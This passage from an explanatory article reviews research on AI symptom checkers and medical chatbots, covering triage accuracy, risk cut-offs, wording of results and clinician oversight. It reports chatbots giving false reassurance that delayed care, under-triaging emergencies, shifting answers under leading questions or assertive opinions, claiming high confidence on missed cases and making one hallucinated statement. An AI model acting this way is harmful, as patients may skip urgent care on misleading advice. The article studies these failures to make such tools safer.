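For this question, typing errors acted much like random error on a form. Emotional language acted more like systematic error, since frightened patients who wrote dramatically were more likely to be advised to stay at home.

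A later study with the same lead author, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite tendency. It compared five models with ten physicians, and most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Rewording the messages often made this worse. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original messages (91.7% against 90.5%), but emotional wording reduced its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

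An LLM did the rewording, so some of it may have changed the medical meaning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewording. Across changes in tone and gender, accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen2.5. It fell by only 1.3 points for MedGemma, a medical model, but MedGemma had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

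The two studies used different models and different rewriting methods, and either could explain the disagreement. None of the models is current. A maker has to test its product on text written the way its users write, and count shifts towards less care separately from shifts towards more.

Irrelevant details can mislead a model too. In one of the chats that Bean and colleagues read, the model expanded on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) cites earlier work in which misleading information in the patient's medical history biased ChatGPT. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also became less accurate when a message included someone else's opinion in assertive terms. A patient could easily include such an opinion, for example by writing "My sister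 is a nurse and she says it's definitely a migraine."

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested leading questions on eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive or a negative way, for example whether it was safe or whether it was dangerous. The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. Leading questions therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, but almost a quarter of answer pairs disagreed even when the wording was identical. The effect was larger in longer conversations when the user kept pressing the same view. These questions were about treatments, so they are only indirect evidence of how models would answer someone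 who asks whether a headache is "just a migraine".

### When the system asks the questions

Doctors don't rely on patients to know which facts matter, and a chatbot needn't either. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this on 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers all worked for Google, and the system used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It randomly gave each person one of five chat designs:

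- a user-led chat, much like an ordinary chatbot;
- an interview with a fixed set of standard medical questions;
- an interview on the same topics, with freedom to rephrase or skip questions;
- an interview in which the model chose its own questions and updated a list of possible conditions after each answer;
- the same kind of interview with a list only at the end.

All four interviews were more accurate than the user-led chat, by 28% on average. A result counted as accurate if the diagnosis a participant later reported was among the five conditions the system listed. The two designs based on standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two in which the model chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The user-led chat was not instructed to list exactly five conditions, so part of its lower accuracy may come from shorter lists rather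 than missing facts.

The 28% gain comes from a subset of the 13,917 people. Only 1,228 of them, about 9%, had a usable chat and reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and clinicians had assessed 517 of these. The researchers found little difference in age, sex or type of illness between those who reported a diagnosis and the rest. But a person who was wrongly reassured and never saw a doctor had no diagnosis to report, so this is another case of verification bias. The researchers also excluded chats with too little information for any assessment, where the interview had failed most completely.

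Diagnostic accuracy also does not show that users seek care safely. A chat that correctly lists a heart attack fourth out of five possible diagnoses counts as a success, even if the user reads only the first three and does not seek care. Across the 1,228 people, an automated check found the reported diagnosis somewhere on the list in 73% of cases, but at the top in only 43%.

In the study by Bean and colleagues, the model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of chats, but people wrote one down afterwards in under 34.5% of cases. The first figure is the closer comparison for SymptomAI's 73%, though still a rough one because the cases and the scoring were different. Nobody tested whether SymptomAI's users could pick out the right condition from its list, so the gap between its 73% and the 34.5% doesn't show that interviewing solved the problem.

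Breda and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to newer Gemini models, which were only slightly more accurate. Even a more capable model can't use information missing from those conversations. It might have collected more by running the interview itself, but testing that would need a new study.

### A headache that began suddenly

Suppose a 20-year-old man types, "Really bad headache since last night and light hurts my eyes. Is it a migraine?" A chatbot that answers only the question might well say it sounds like one and advise painkillers and a dark room.

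The system should first ask him how long the pain took to reach its worst, with a choice of seconds, minutes, hours or days. He answers that it took seconds, while he was at the cinema. A severe headache that peaks that quickly can mean bleeding around the brain, so the system should skip its remaining questions and immediately change its advice to getting emergency care now.

If he had answered "hours", the system would still need to ask whether he had a stiff neck, a fever or a rash, whether he had felt confused or weak on one side, and whether he had hit his head. A yes to any of these could also call for urgent care. If he answered no to all of them and had had several similar headaches that a doctor diagnosed as migraine, the original advice might be reasonable.

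Bean and colleagues found almost this situation in two of their chats. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail only partly excuses the second reply. Those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis, which was enough reason to advise urgent care or at least ask another question.

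A thorough interview can still leave out an important question. SymptomAI's fixed questions cover when the symptoms started, how severe they are, how often they occur and what makes them better or worse. They don't cover how quickly the symptoms developed, so "last night" would be a complete answer to the question about when they started. Breda and colleagues also published a failed chat in which the system asked a user five questions about a headache in one message, none of them about how suddenly it had begun.

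The system in that chat also asked too much at once. The user's first message was only "Fatigue", and the system replied with four sets of questions. The user answered "Headache". After the five headache questions, the user went back to the fatigue and said it had lasted about a year, and the system gave general advice about tiredness without mentioning the headache again. The interview designs limited each message to two questions, and in a successful example the user answered nearly all the questions. Two transcripts are weak evidence, but most people would find two questions easier to answer than five.

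Most of the interview designs also allowed only six turns, enough for about a dozen questions at most, so questions that could reveal an emergency should come before those about daily life or family history. As on a form, the system should also read the facts back before it gives non-urgent advice. The man with the headache might then notice that "gradual onset" is wrong, even though he had not thought to mention the onset.

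### Letting a flowchart choose the next question

A maker can also use the LLM only to interpret what the user writes, and choose the questions by medical rules. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from 100 flowcharts in an American Medical Association guide. The LLM picks a chart that fits the person's main problem, then interprets each reply as a yes, a no or neither. If a reply is vague or off topic, the system asks the question again. Clinicians can read and correct the charts, which they can't do with an LLM's internal workings.

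The system handled 99.1% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably. For short replies, like those people often type on a phone, the figure was 98.1%. If errors were independent, a person who gave ten short replies would have about a 17% chance of at least one mishandled reply.

Choosing the chart was harder for the system, which picked the right one for 84.7% of simulated opening messages. It tended to err when related symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, appeared together. The woman with a cough and breathlessness had the same difficulty with NHS 111 online, where she had to choose one symptom. The right chart was among the three closest matches 95.3% of the time, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing users all three. But users would then have to choose, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not good at choosing between a model's suggestions.

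LLMs wrote all of these test messages. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in that study, so the flowchart system's figures show that the method can work but not how well it would work for the public.

### What questions cannot recover

Users can't report some facts, however good the question is. A person can't see a changing mole on their own back, hear their own heart murmur or feel that their blood pressure is high. A doctor who presses on a painful abdomen learns something the patient could not have described. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that confirming many illnesses requires a physical examination or laboratory tests. The user who typed "Fatigue" later reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. Better questions might have made a thyroid problem seem more likely, but a doctor would still have needed a blood test to confirm it.

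Illness can also make users' answers unreliable. Someone who is confused may not know it, and some people who have had a stroke are unaware that one arm is weak. Other users answer sincerely but wrongly, such as a woman who does not know she is pregnant. A few hold facts back on purpose, as one participant did to test the model's suggestions.

For these cases, the system needs a way to stop asking the user and get the information another way. It could ask for another person to look at the user's back, request a blood pressure reading, or advise an examination without first listing possible conditions. It should never treat "I can't tell" as "no". If a user can't tell whether their face is drooping and nobody is there to look, the safe response is to treat the answer as a possible yes.

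## Setting cut-offs and wording results so that care is not delayed

If a tool treats "I can't tell" as a possible yes, it will send some healthy people to hospital, and if it treats it as a no, it will keep some ill people at home. Every tool makes both kinds of mistake, and the cut-off largely determines how many of each. The wording of the result affects what people then do.

### Working out a cut-off from the harms

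Suppose a tool estimates that a woman has a probability *p* of having a condition. If it refers her and she is healthy, she suffers the harm of an unneeded referral, *H*. If it doesn't refer her and she is ill, she suffers the harm of a missed case, *M*, which is how much worse off she is than if the tool had referred her. The expected harm of referring her is (1 − *p*) × *H*, and the expected harm of not referring her is *p* × *M*. Referring her is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which is the case when:

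*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as an unneeded referral, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Among 1,000 people who each have a 5% risk, referring everyone causes 950 unneeded referrals. Referring no one causes 50 missed cases, which are as bad as 950 unneeded referrals (50 × 19). If their risk were 8%, referring everyone would cause 920 unneeded referrals, while referring no one would do as much harm as 1,520, so it would be better to refer them.

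| How many times worse a miss is | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

A maker who already has a cut-off can use the formula in reverse. The 15% cut-off in the diabetes example implies that a missed case is about 5.7 times as bad as an unneeded blood test. If nobody involved would defend that ratio, the cut-off needs to change.

The formula also shows when a low-risk result should not affect the advice. Among people the hypothetical tool in the first section did not flag, 1.3% of those without symptoms and 9.7% of those with symptoms were ill. With a 5% cut-off, those without symptoms can reasonably go without a referral. Those with symptoms are still well above the cut-off after a "low-risk" result, so they should see a clinician whether or not the tool flags them.

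This reasoning assumes that the tool is well calibrated. If entry errors halve everyone's predicted risk, a person with a true risk of 10% gets a result of 5%. Using a 5% cut-off then means referring people only when their true risk is at least 10%, which counts a miss as 9 times as bad as an unneeded referral instead of 19 times.

A triage tool needs several cut-offs, one for each step up in urgency, and the ratio will differ between them. A day's delay could kill someone with meningitis but would make little difference to most people with undiagnosed type 2 diabetes.

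### Who should choose the ratio

The ratio is a value judgement that a developer should not make alone. Some developers also have a financial interest in where the cut-off is set. A low cut-off benefits a company that sells follow-up tests, while a high one can reduce an insurer's claims. It would be better for likely users, clinicians who treat the condition and the service that will receive the referrals to agree on the ratio, and for the developer to publish it with the intended-use statement.

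Few people can say offhand how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary test. A more natural question is "How many healthy people would you send for this blood test to find one person with diabetes?" If patients say 49 and the health service says 9, the cut-offs are 2% (1 in 50) and 10% (1 in 10). The tool's maker can then count the users whose risk is between the two. If there are few, the disagreement hardly matters.

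A patient referred unnecessarily may lose a day's pay, face a bill, worry for a week or have a further test with its own risks. At ten minutes each, the hypothetical tool's 190 false alarms per 1,000 people without symptoms would take clinicians about 32 hours. Other patients may then wait longer, so over-referral can itself delay care. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* notes that symptom checkers generally err towards urgency, and that systematic reviews have found no evidence that this harms patient safety. But harm to people further back in the queue would be hard to detect.

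### The ChatGPT Health test and the reply to it

In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched the month before. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 60 cases and three doctors agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms. Across the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

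That figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a reply from Macquarie University in Sydney. These were the only cases in which emergency care was the single correct answer. They covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), each with and without test results. Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 responses were under-triaged. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. A doctor who audited part of the Macquarie work did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

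The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases, in one version each, to six other models and varied the format:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
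| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

When the models answered the rewritten cases in free text, every under-triaged answer was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Most of these answers advised same-day care, and emergency care if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, but each had to be scored as a single letter. On a separate asthma case, free text led to more urgent advice. Three models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer in their own words, but chose the emergency letter in at most 6 of 25.

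The 51.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the reply doesn't show that the product reliably recommends emergency care when it is needed, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access it in Australia and tested only other models. ChatGPT Health advised less than emergency care in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In one asthma case, according to Mount Sinai, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. The six other models also mostly failed to choose emergency care for the asthma case without test results, whatever the format.

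ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but it did so less reliably when they described how they planned to harm themselves than in lower-risk cases. The reply also does not address this finding.

Advice that depends on a further check may be sensible, but it leaves part of the triage to the patient. Someone who feels too ill to look for a glucose meter may never act on the advice that follows the check. The better answers advised emergency care if the person could not check.

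### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A larger test found far fewer missed emergencies but many false alarms. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 errors across all levels, 763 were too urgent, and more than half of the routine cases got advice to seek care sooner than necessary. Emergencies made up a quarter of the test cases but are much rarer among ordinary users, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of errors in practice.

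The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the cut-offs between triage levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, and moving a cut-off reduces one error while increasing the other. Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's cut-offs using one set of messages, then applied them to fresh messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies, but nobody has shown that the adjustment would work on new cases.

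A tool's maker can't substitute a chatbot's stated confidence for a risk estimate. In this test, the chatbots reported high confidence 96% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed.

The test was also easier than real use because each message contained every relevant fact and was typically over 500 words long. Newer models have since come out, but they are not necessarily safer. In four comparisons of an older and a newer chatbot from the same family, the newer one caught a larger share of emergencies in two, a smaller share in one and the same share in one.

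Product design and the available information also affect under-triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test. All its misses were in the versions without test results, which are closest to what a patient at home could provide.

### From advice to an actual visit

A tool's advice can delay care or help the user only if the user follows it. Studies therefore need to measure separately what the tool advises, what the user then plans to do and what the user does. Few measure all three. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice came largely from stated intentions.

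Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, did follow people as far as the visit. They studied the symptom checker Ada inside the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Users stated what care they planned to seek before the assessment and again after reading the advice. The researchers then looked for a visit in the medical records and emailed people who had none. Three senior doctors, who did not know what Ada had advised, judged what care each person had needed. These are the results for people who did not go to the emergency department:

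| Stage | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| The user's plan before the assessment | 30% |
| Ada's advice | 77% |
| The user's plan after reading the advice | 35% |
| The care the user actually sought | 64% |

Good advice barely improved people's plans, yet their eventual visits were much more appropriate. One likely reason is that the app showed links for booking a video consultation or same-day appointment only after people had stated their second plan. The researchers had no data on who clicked the links, so they can't separate the effect of the links from that of the advice. There was also no control group, and some people would have changed their minds anyway as their symptoms developed. Still, only 45% of users followed the plan they made after reading the advice, so their intentions were a poor predictor of their behaviour.

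Primary care visits were more common than planned (42% compared with 16%), and specialist visits were less common (30% compared with 50%). Emergency visits were also more common than planned (21% compared with 13%), although the paper's discussion describes a reduction. The rise isn't necessarily bad, because 54 of the 95 emergency visits that the doctors considered appropriate were by people who had not originally planned one. Some of them may have gone sooner because of Ada, while others may have become more ill.

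There were few signs of harm. Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. The doctors could judge 29 of these decisions and agreed with 27. Of the other two patients, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture, and Ada had advised both to seek emergency care. Cotte and colleagues also report that only 5 of 207 people who chose less urgent care than planned later needed emergency care, compared with 13 return visits among 132 people who had gone straight to the emergency department. That comparison overstates the tool's safety, because people who go straight to an emergency department are probably sicker, and at most 37 of the 207 had planned emergency care.

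The study was unlikely to detect false reassurance. The doctors had no notes on the 50 people who looked after themselves at home, and the researchers never learned what another 749 participants did. To take part, users had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which people who meant to stay at home had little reason to do. The first author works for Ada Health, which makes the tool. The results are encouraging for people who already want care and can get it quickly, but they provide little evidence about people who read mild advice and don't seek care.

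Other evidence of benefit does not go beyond intentions. Cotte and colleagues cite a randomized trial, conducted outside clinical settings, in which a symptom checker raised laypeople's triage accuracy from 53% to 65% without increasing under-triage. In the survey for *The Impact and Perception of England's Web-Based Heart Age Test*, 76% of 819 users said they would accept an NHS Health Check, but only 29% intended to book a cholesterol test, and 18% planned to do nothing. The researchers interviewed 33 of the users about a week later, and one described a follow-up that had revealed high blood pressure. England was in lockdown at the time, which probably discouraged visits. A few people whose heart age was higher than their real age dismissed the result because they had not been able to enter their blood pressure or cholesterol. Filling in missing values with averages can therefore also give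 people a reason to ignore a warning.

### Skipped visits and earlier ones

Three recent surveys asked people directly whether AI had changed their use of care. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a nationally representative survey from late 2025. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed Polish adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. The British insurer AXA Health commissioned the third survey, reported in *AXA RESEARCH SHOWS AI IS DRIVING PEOPLE TO DELAY CARE*.

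| Survey | Less or later care | Earlier or extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese: people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | 14% skipped a visit in that time | 22% said AI helped them identify a problem earlier |
| Wójcik and colleagues: 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit | 28% had at some time given up a visit | 52% had booked a visit sooner |
| AXA Health: people who check symptoms with AI | 59% had delayed speaking to a professional | 59% had sought help that they later found they didn't need |

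The percentages differ partly because the surveys covered different people and periods, and partly because of how the questions were worded. On the Polish survey's question about AI's overall influence on the decision to see a doctor, 35% of respondents said AI had sped up the decision, 33% said AI had delayed it or led them not to go, and 32% said it had made no difference.

The American figure is probably the most useful, because of the sample and the question. *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* shows that West Health-Gallup asked about a provider "you otherwise would have seen". KFF, an American health research organisation, found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional, but many of them may never have intended to.

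AXA Health also reports that among people who don't use AI, only 23% had delayed care after digital reassurance and 27% had sought unneeded care. But people who check their symptoms with AI may worry more or look things up more often, so AI use may not explain the whole gap.

None of the surveys established whether the skipped visits were necessary. A patient who stays home with a cold, which benefits everyone, is counted the same way as one who stays home with a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal. The reports of earlier visits have the same weakness, because an early visit can also be unnecessary.

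Individual cases show that serious delays happen. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who got treatment significantly later because they relied on a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain, and often a warning of a stroke. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by a Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism.

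Some individuals also report benefits. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, some people who tended to avoid doctors said AI had persuaded them to consider going, and some anxious people said it had calmed them. A Reddit user quoted in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* used ChatGPT to find an earlier appointment instead of waiting six months.

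Tools delay some visits and bring others forward, but there is no good estimate of the net effect on health. Estimating it would require comparing users with similar non-users and following both groups until it was clear who had been ill. Until then, it makes sense to concentrate on the result most likely to do harm, which is a reassuring one given to a person with symptoms.

### Safeguards around the result

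Questions about emergencies should come before any score, like the symptom questions in the sounder diabetes statement. They should cover chest pain, severe breathlessness, signs of a stroke and thoughts of suicide, and a yes to any of them should lead straight to emergency help. A chatbot has to keep checking for these throughout, because a user may not mention chest pain until late in the conversation. The ChatGPT Health findings suggest testing these triggers with explicit statements as well as vague ones.

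**A tool should never give an "all clear" to someone with symptoms.** *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* reports on interviews with patients whose earlier investigations had found nothing wrong, and explores how that result influenced the way they interpreted later symptoms. Some waited weeks or months before seeking help. Interviews can't show how common this is, but an all-clear from a website would rest on less evidence than these patients' results did, because the website has only the user's answers.

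Makers of these tools may feel commercial pressure to reassure people. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, feeling reassured by a tool was one of the main factors associated with using one. A maker who measures success by satisfaction or repeat visits could easily end up with a tool that reassures people too much.

Results should come with specific safety-netting advice explaining which changes or symptoms should make a person seek care, whatever the result was. The advice should name the symptom, a date and a place to go, such as "If you still have the cough on 20 December, ring your GP practice that day." Wording such as "See a doctor if symptoms persist" leaves the user to decide what "persist" means. The advice should also cover new symptoms, since a result from March does not account for a lump that appears in June.

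**Every result should include a next step that the user can take.** *Exploring Laypersons' Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* reports that people sometimes reject advice that doesn't match their expectations or that they can't act on, for instance because the surgery is closed. Participants in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* relied more on advice that referred to the situation they had described. The Portuguese results also suggest that a booking button may achieve more than further explanation.

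| Result | Next step | If the user can't do that |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency symptom | Call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now | Ask anyone nearby to call |
| Other symptoms | Have an examination by a stated date | Ring a nurse or urgent-care line the same day |
| No symptoms, risk at or above the cut-off | Book the test by a stated date | Use a pharmacy or community clinic that offers it |
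| No symptoms, risk below the cut-off | Keep existing appointments and repeat the questionnaire on a stated date | Set a reminder, and seek care if a listed symptom begins |
| Not enough information for a result | Have the missing measurement taken | Ask the service for a free or home measurement |

"See your doctor" does not help someone who turned to the tool because they couldn't see one. Raynes and Maese report that 16% of recent users had used AI because they could not access a provider and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. Among households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% gave cost as a reason, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. A tool can ask whether the user can get an appointment in time. If not, it should list free or cheaper services that are open now and show how long it is safe to keep trying for an appointment before going to urgent care. For some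 results, a clinician should contact the user, which requires staff as well as software.

### Rewriting a falsely reassuring message

The woman of 61 with a month-long cough and new breathlessness might try a lung cancer calculator and get this result:

> Good news! Your risk of lung cancer is low (1.2%). You're all clear. This is not a diagnosis. If you are worried, please speak to your doctor.

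Even if the percentage is accurate, she may have pneumonia, heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, and the calculator doesn't estimate the risk of any of these. The last sentence makes seeing a doctor depend on whether she is worried, but the first three have just given her a reason not to worry.

A safer tool would first ask about emergency symptoms. If she had none, it would show her this:

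> **Ring your GP practice today and ask to be seen this week.** You have had a cough for a month and have recently become short of breath, so a clinician needs to examine you to find out why. This questionnaire can't rule out a serious cause. You could tell the receptionist, "I'm 61, I've had a cough for a month and now I'm getting short of breath." **If the practice can't see you this week, or your breathing gets worse, call 111 the same day.** **Call 999 now** if you can't finish a sentence without stopping for breath, have chest pain, cough up more than a few spots of blood, or have blue or grey lips. Keep the appointment even if the cough improves.

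Clinicians would have to approve the symptoms and time limits, and the maker would have to check that users understand them. The new message gives no percentage, because no score from this calculator should change what she does next. The sentence for the receptionist describes the user's symptoms and doesn't mention the tool. In the Polish survey, 428 people said they had not told a doctor about using AI, and 88% of them said one reason was fear of a negative reaction.

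If she had no symptoms, the tool could reasonably show her the 1.2%. It should still call the result a low risk of lung cancer, not an "all clear", and tell her that a cough lasting more than three weeks is a reason to ring the practice, however low her score.

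## Deciding what clinicians review, and when

Because the tool asked the 61-year-old woman about her breathing, the rewritten message tells her to ring her GP practice. If she mentions only the cough and the tool never asks about her breathing, she may get a low-risk result. A clinician who read her answers might notice that information about her breathing was missing, but the service has to decide whether a clinician reads them and, if so, whether before or after she sees the result.

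Clinician oversight means review by a clinician who has the information, time and authority to change what happens to the user. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens to the woman with the cough | Errors it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | A clinician watching the chat can ask about her breathing | Missed questions, false statements and distress, while the user is still there | A clinician's time for the whole of every chat |
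| Approval before the user sees a result | A clinician reads her answers, holds back the result and rings her | Bad advice and gaps in the history, before the user acts on them | A few minutes per user, and a wait for everyone |
| Review before a visit | If she has an appointment, her doctor can ask about her breathing there | Wrong or missing facts, in people who attend | Reading time before each visit |
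| Review of flagged cases only | Nobody reads her answers | False alarms | A few minutes per flagged user |
| Later sampling | A clinician may read her answers, perhaps weeks later | Faults that recur across many users | Little time, but any harm may already have happened |

Advice to call an ambulance should never wait for a clinician's approval, whichever arrangement a service chooses.

### Live supervision at a Boston clinic

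AMIE is a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients completed a text chat with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an appointment for a new problem.

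One of seven doctors watched each chat live on a video call while the patient shared their screen. The doctors had instructions to stop a chat if they feared immediate harm to anyone, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After each chat, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

The doctors never had to stop a chat, which is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out that about 3% of chats would need stopping. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public would be. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people whose main complaint was about mental health. AMIE therefore never had to send a real patient to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues say that its ability to do so has not been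 studied. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they typed. Google's parent company paid for the study.

The doctors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat, and the published accounts differ on how often. The preprint describes three occasions. One doctor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, that version reports one hallucination (a made-up statement) and five chats in which someone added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors corrected or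 added to up to six chats.

The hallucination is probably the wrong date for the operation. If so, both versions report the same single correction and differ only in how many chats needed extra information (two in the preprint, five in *The Lancet*). Neither news report explains the increase. The journal version may include smaller additions that the doctors made when they spoke to patients afterwards.

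There were no safety stops, but doctors added or corrected something in 3% to 6% of chats, depending on the count. Two of the three remarks in the preprint were about possible emergencies. Even with supervision, Hits Radio reports, a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

Live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole chat, and that doctor could often ask the questions instead. In Boston, some patients also needed help logging in and sharing their screen, which required a laptop or desktop computer. About 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their device, and the participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients with new health problems.

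The arrangement makes more sense for a limited period, such as the first weeks of a new tool or just after a major change. In the Boston study, AMIE became slow after 50 chats, so the researchers switched it to a faster model. Doctors were already watching in case the new model behaved differently.

### Approval before the user sees the result

A clinician can also review the conversation after it ends but before the patient gets any advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that works this way. It asks about the patient's symptoms and history but gives no personal diagnosis or advice, and a second AI agent checks each reply and removes any it finds. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the full transcript,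 edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a consultation.

The researchers, most of whom worked for Google, used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the interviews and drafted the notes under the same rules. AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group. The reviewing doctors also made better decisions when AMIE had done the interview.

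Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, because its set-up differs from existing practice. They also report that review took less of a doctor's time than a full consultation, but they took the consultation times from earlier work.

A better draft leaves the reviewer with less to correct, but the remaining errors can be hard to spot. In one example from Vedadi and colleagues, AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Nothing in the note was false, so a doctor checking each sentence could have approved it. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports that omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test or ask about a symptom, made up 76.6% of the errors in one evaluation of medical advice from AI. The reviewer therefore needs a short list of what the draft should contain, including answers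 to the emergency questions, a next step with a date, and safety-netting advice.

Review also delays advice. If a user finishes the questions at 11 p.m. on a Saturday and the reviewer starts work on Monday, the user waits a day and a half. Brodeur and colleagues describe a stricter standard at the French company Alan, where a doctor must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. Few services could afford the staff to do that around the clock. A cheaper compromise is to release emergency advice at once, tell everyone else when to expect an answer, and give them safety-netting advice to follow in the meantime.

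### Review before a visit

The Boston clinicians who saw the patients afterwards were supposed to read AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment. They completed surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had had no chance to read the material. The other 38 visits have no survey, so the share of visits with a prepared clinician could be anywhere from 45% to 84%.

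The main obstacle was logistics. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians disliked receiving transcripts outside their preparation time because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. When a trainee saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, although a senior doctor oversaw the final plan.

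Clinicians found the material helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it, and in 57% they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them.

Review before a visit can save time too. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomized trial at two centres in China, in which a chatbot called PreA took patients' histories and wrote a report for the specialist. Among the 2,069 patients analysed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. But shorter consultations aren't necessarily safer, and a specialist with three minutes may not question much of the report.

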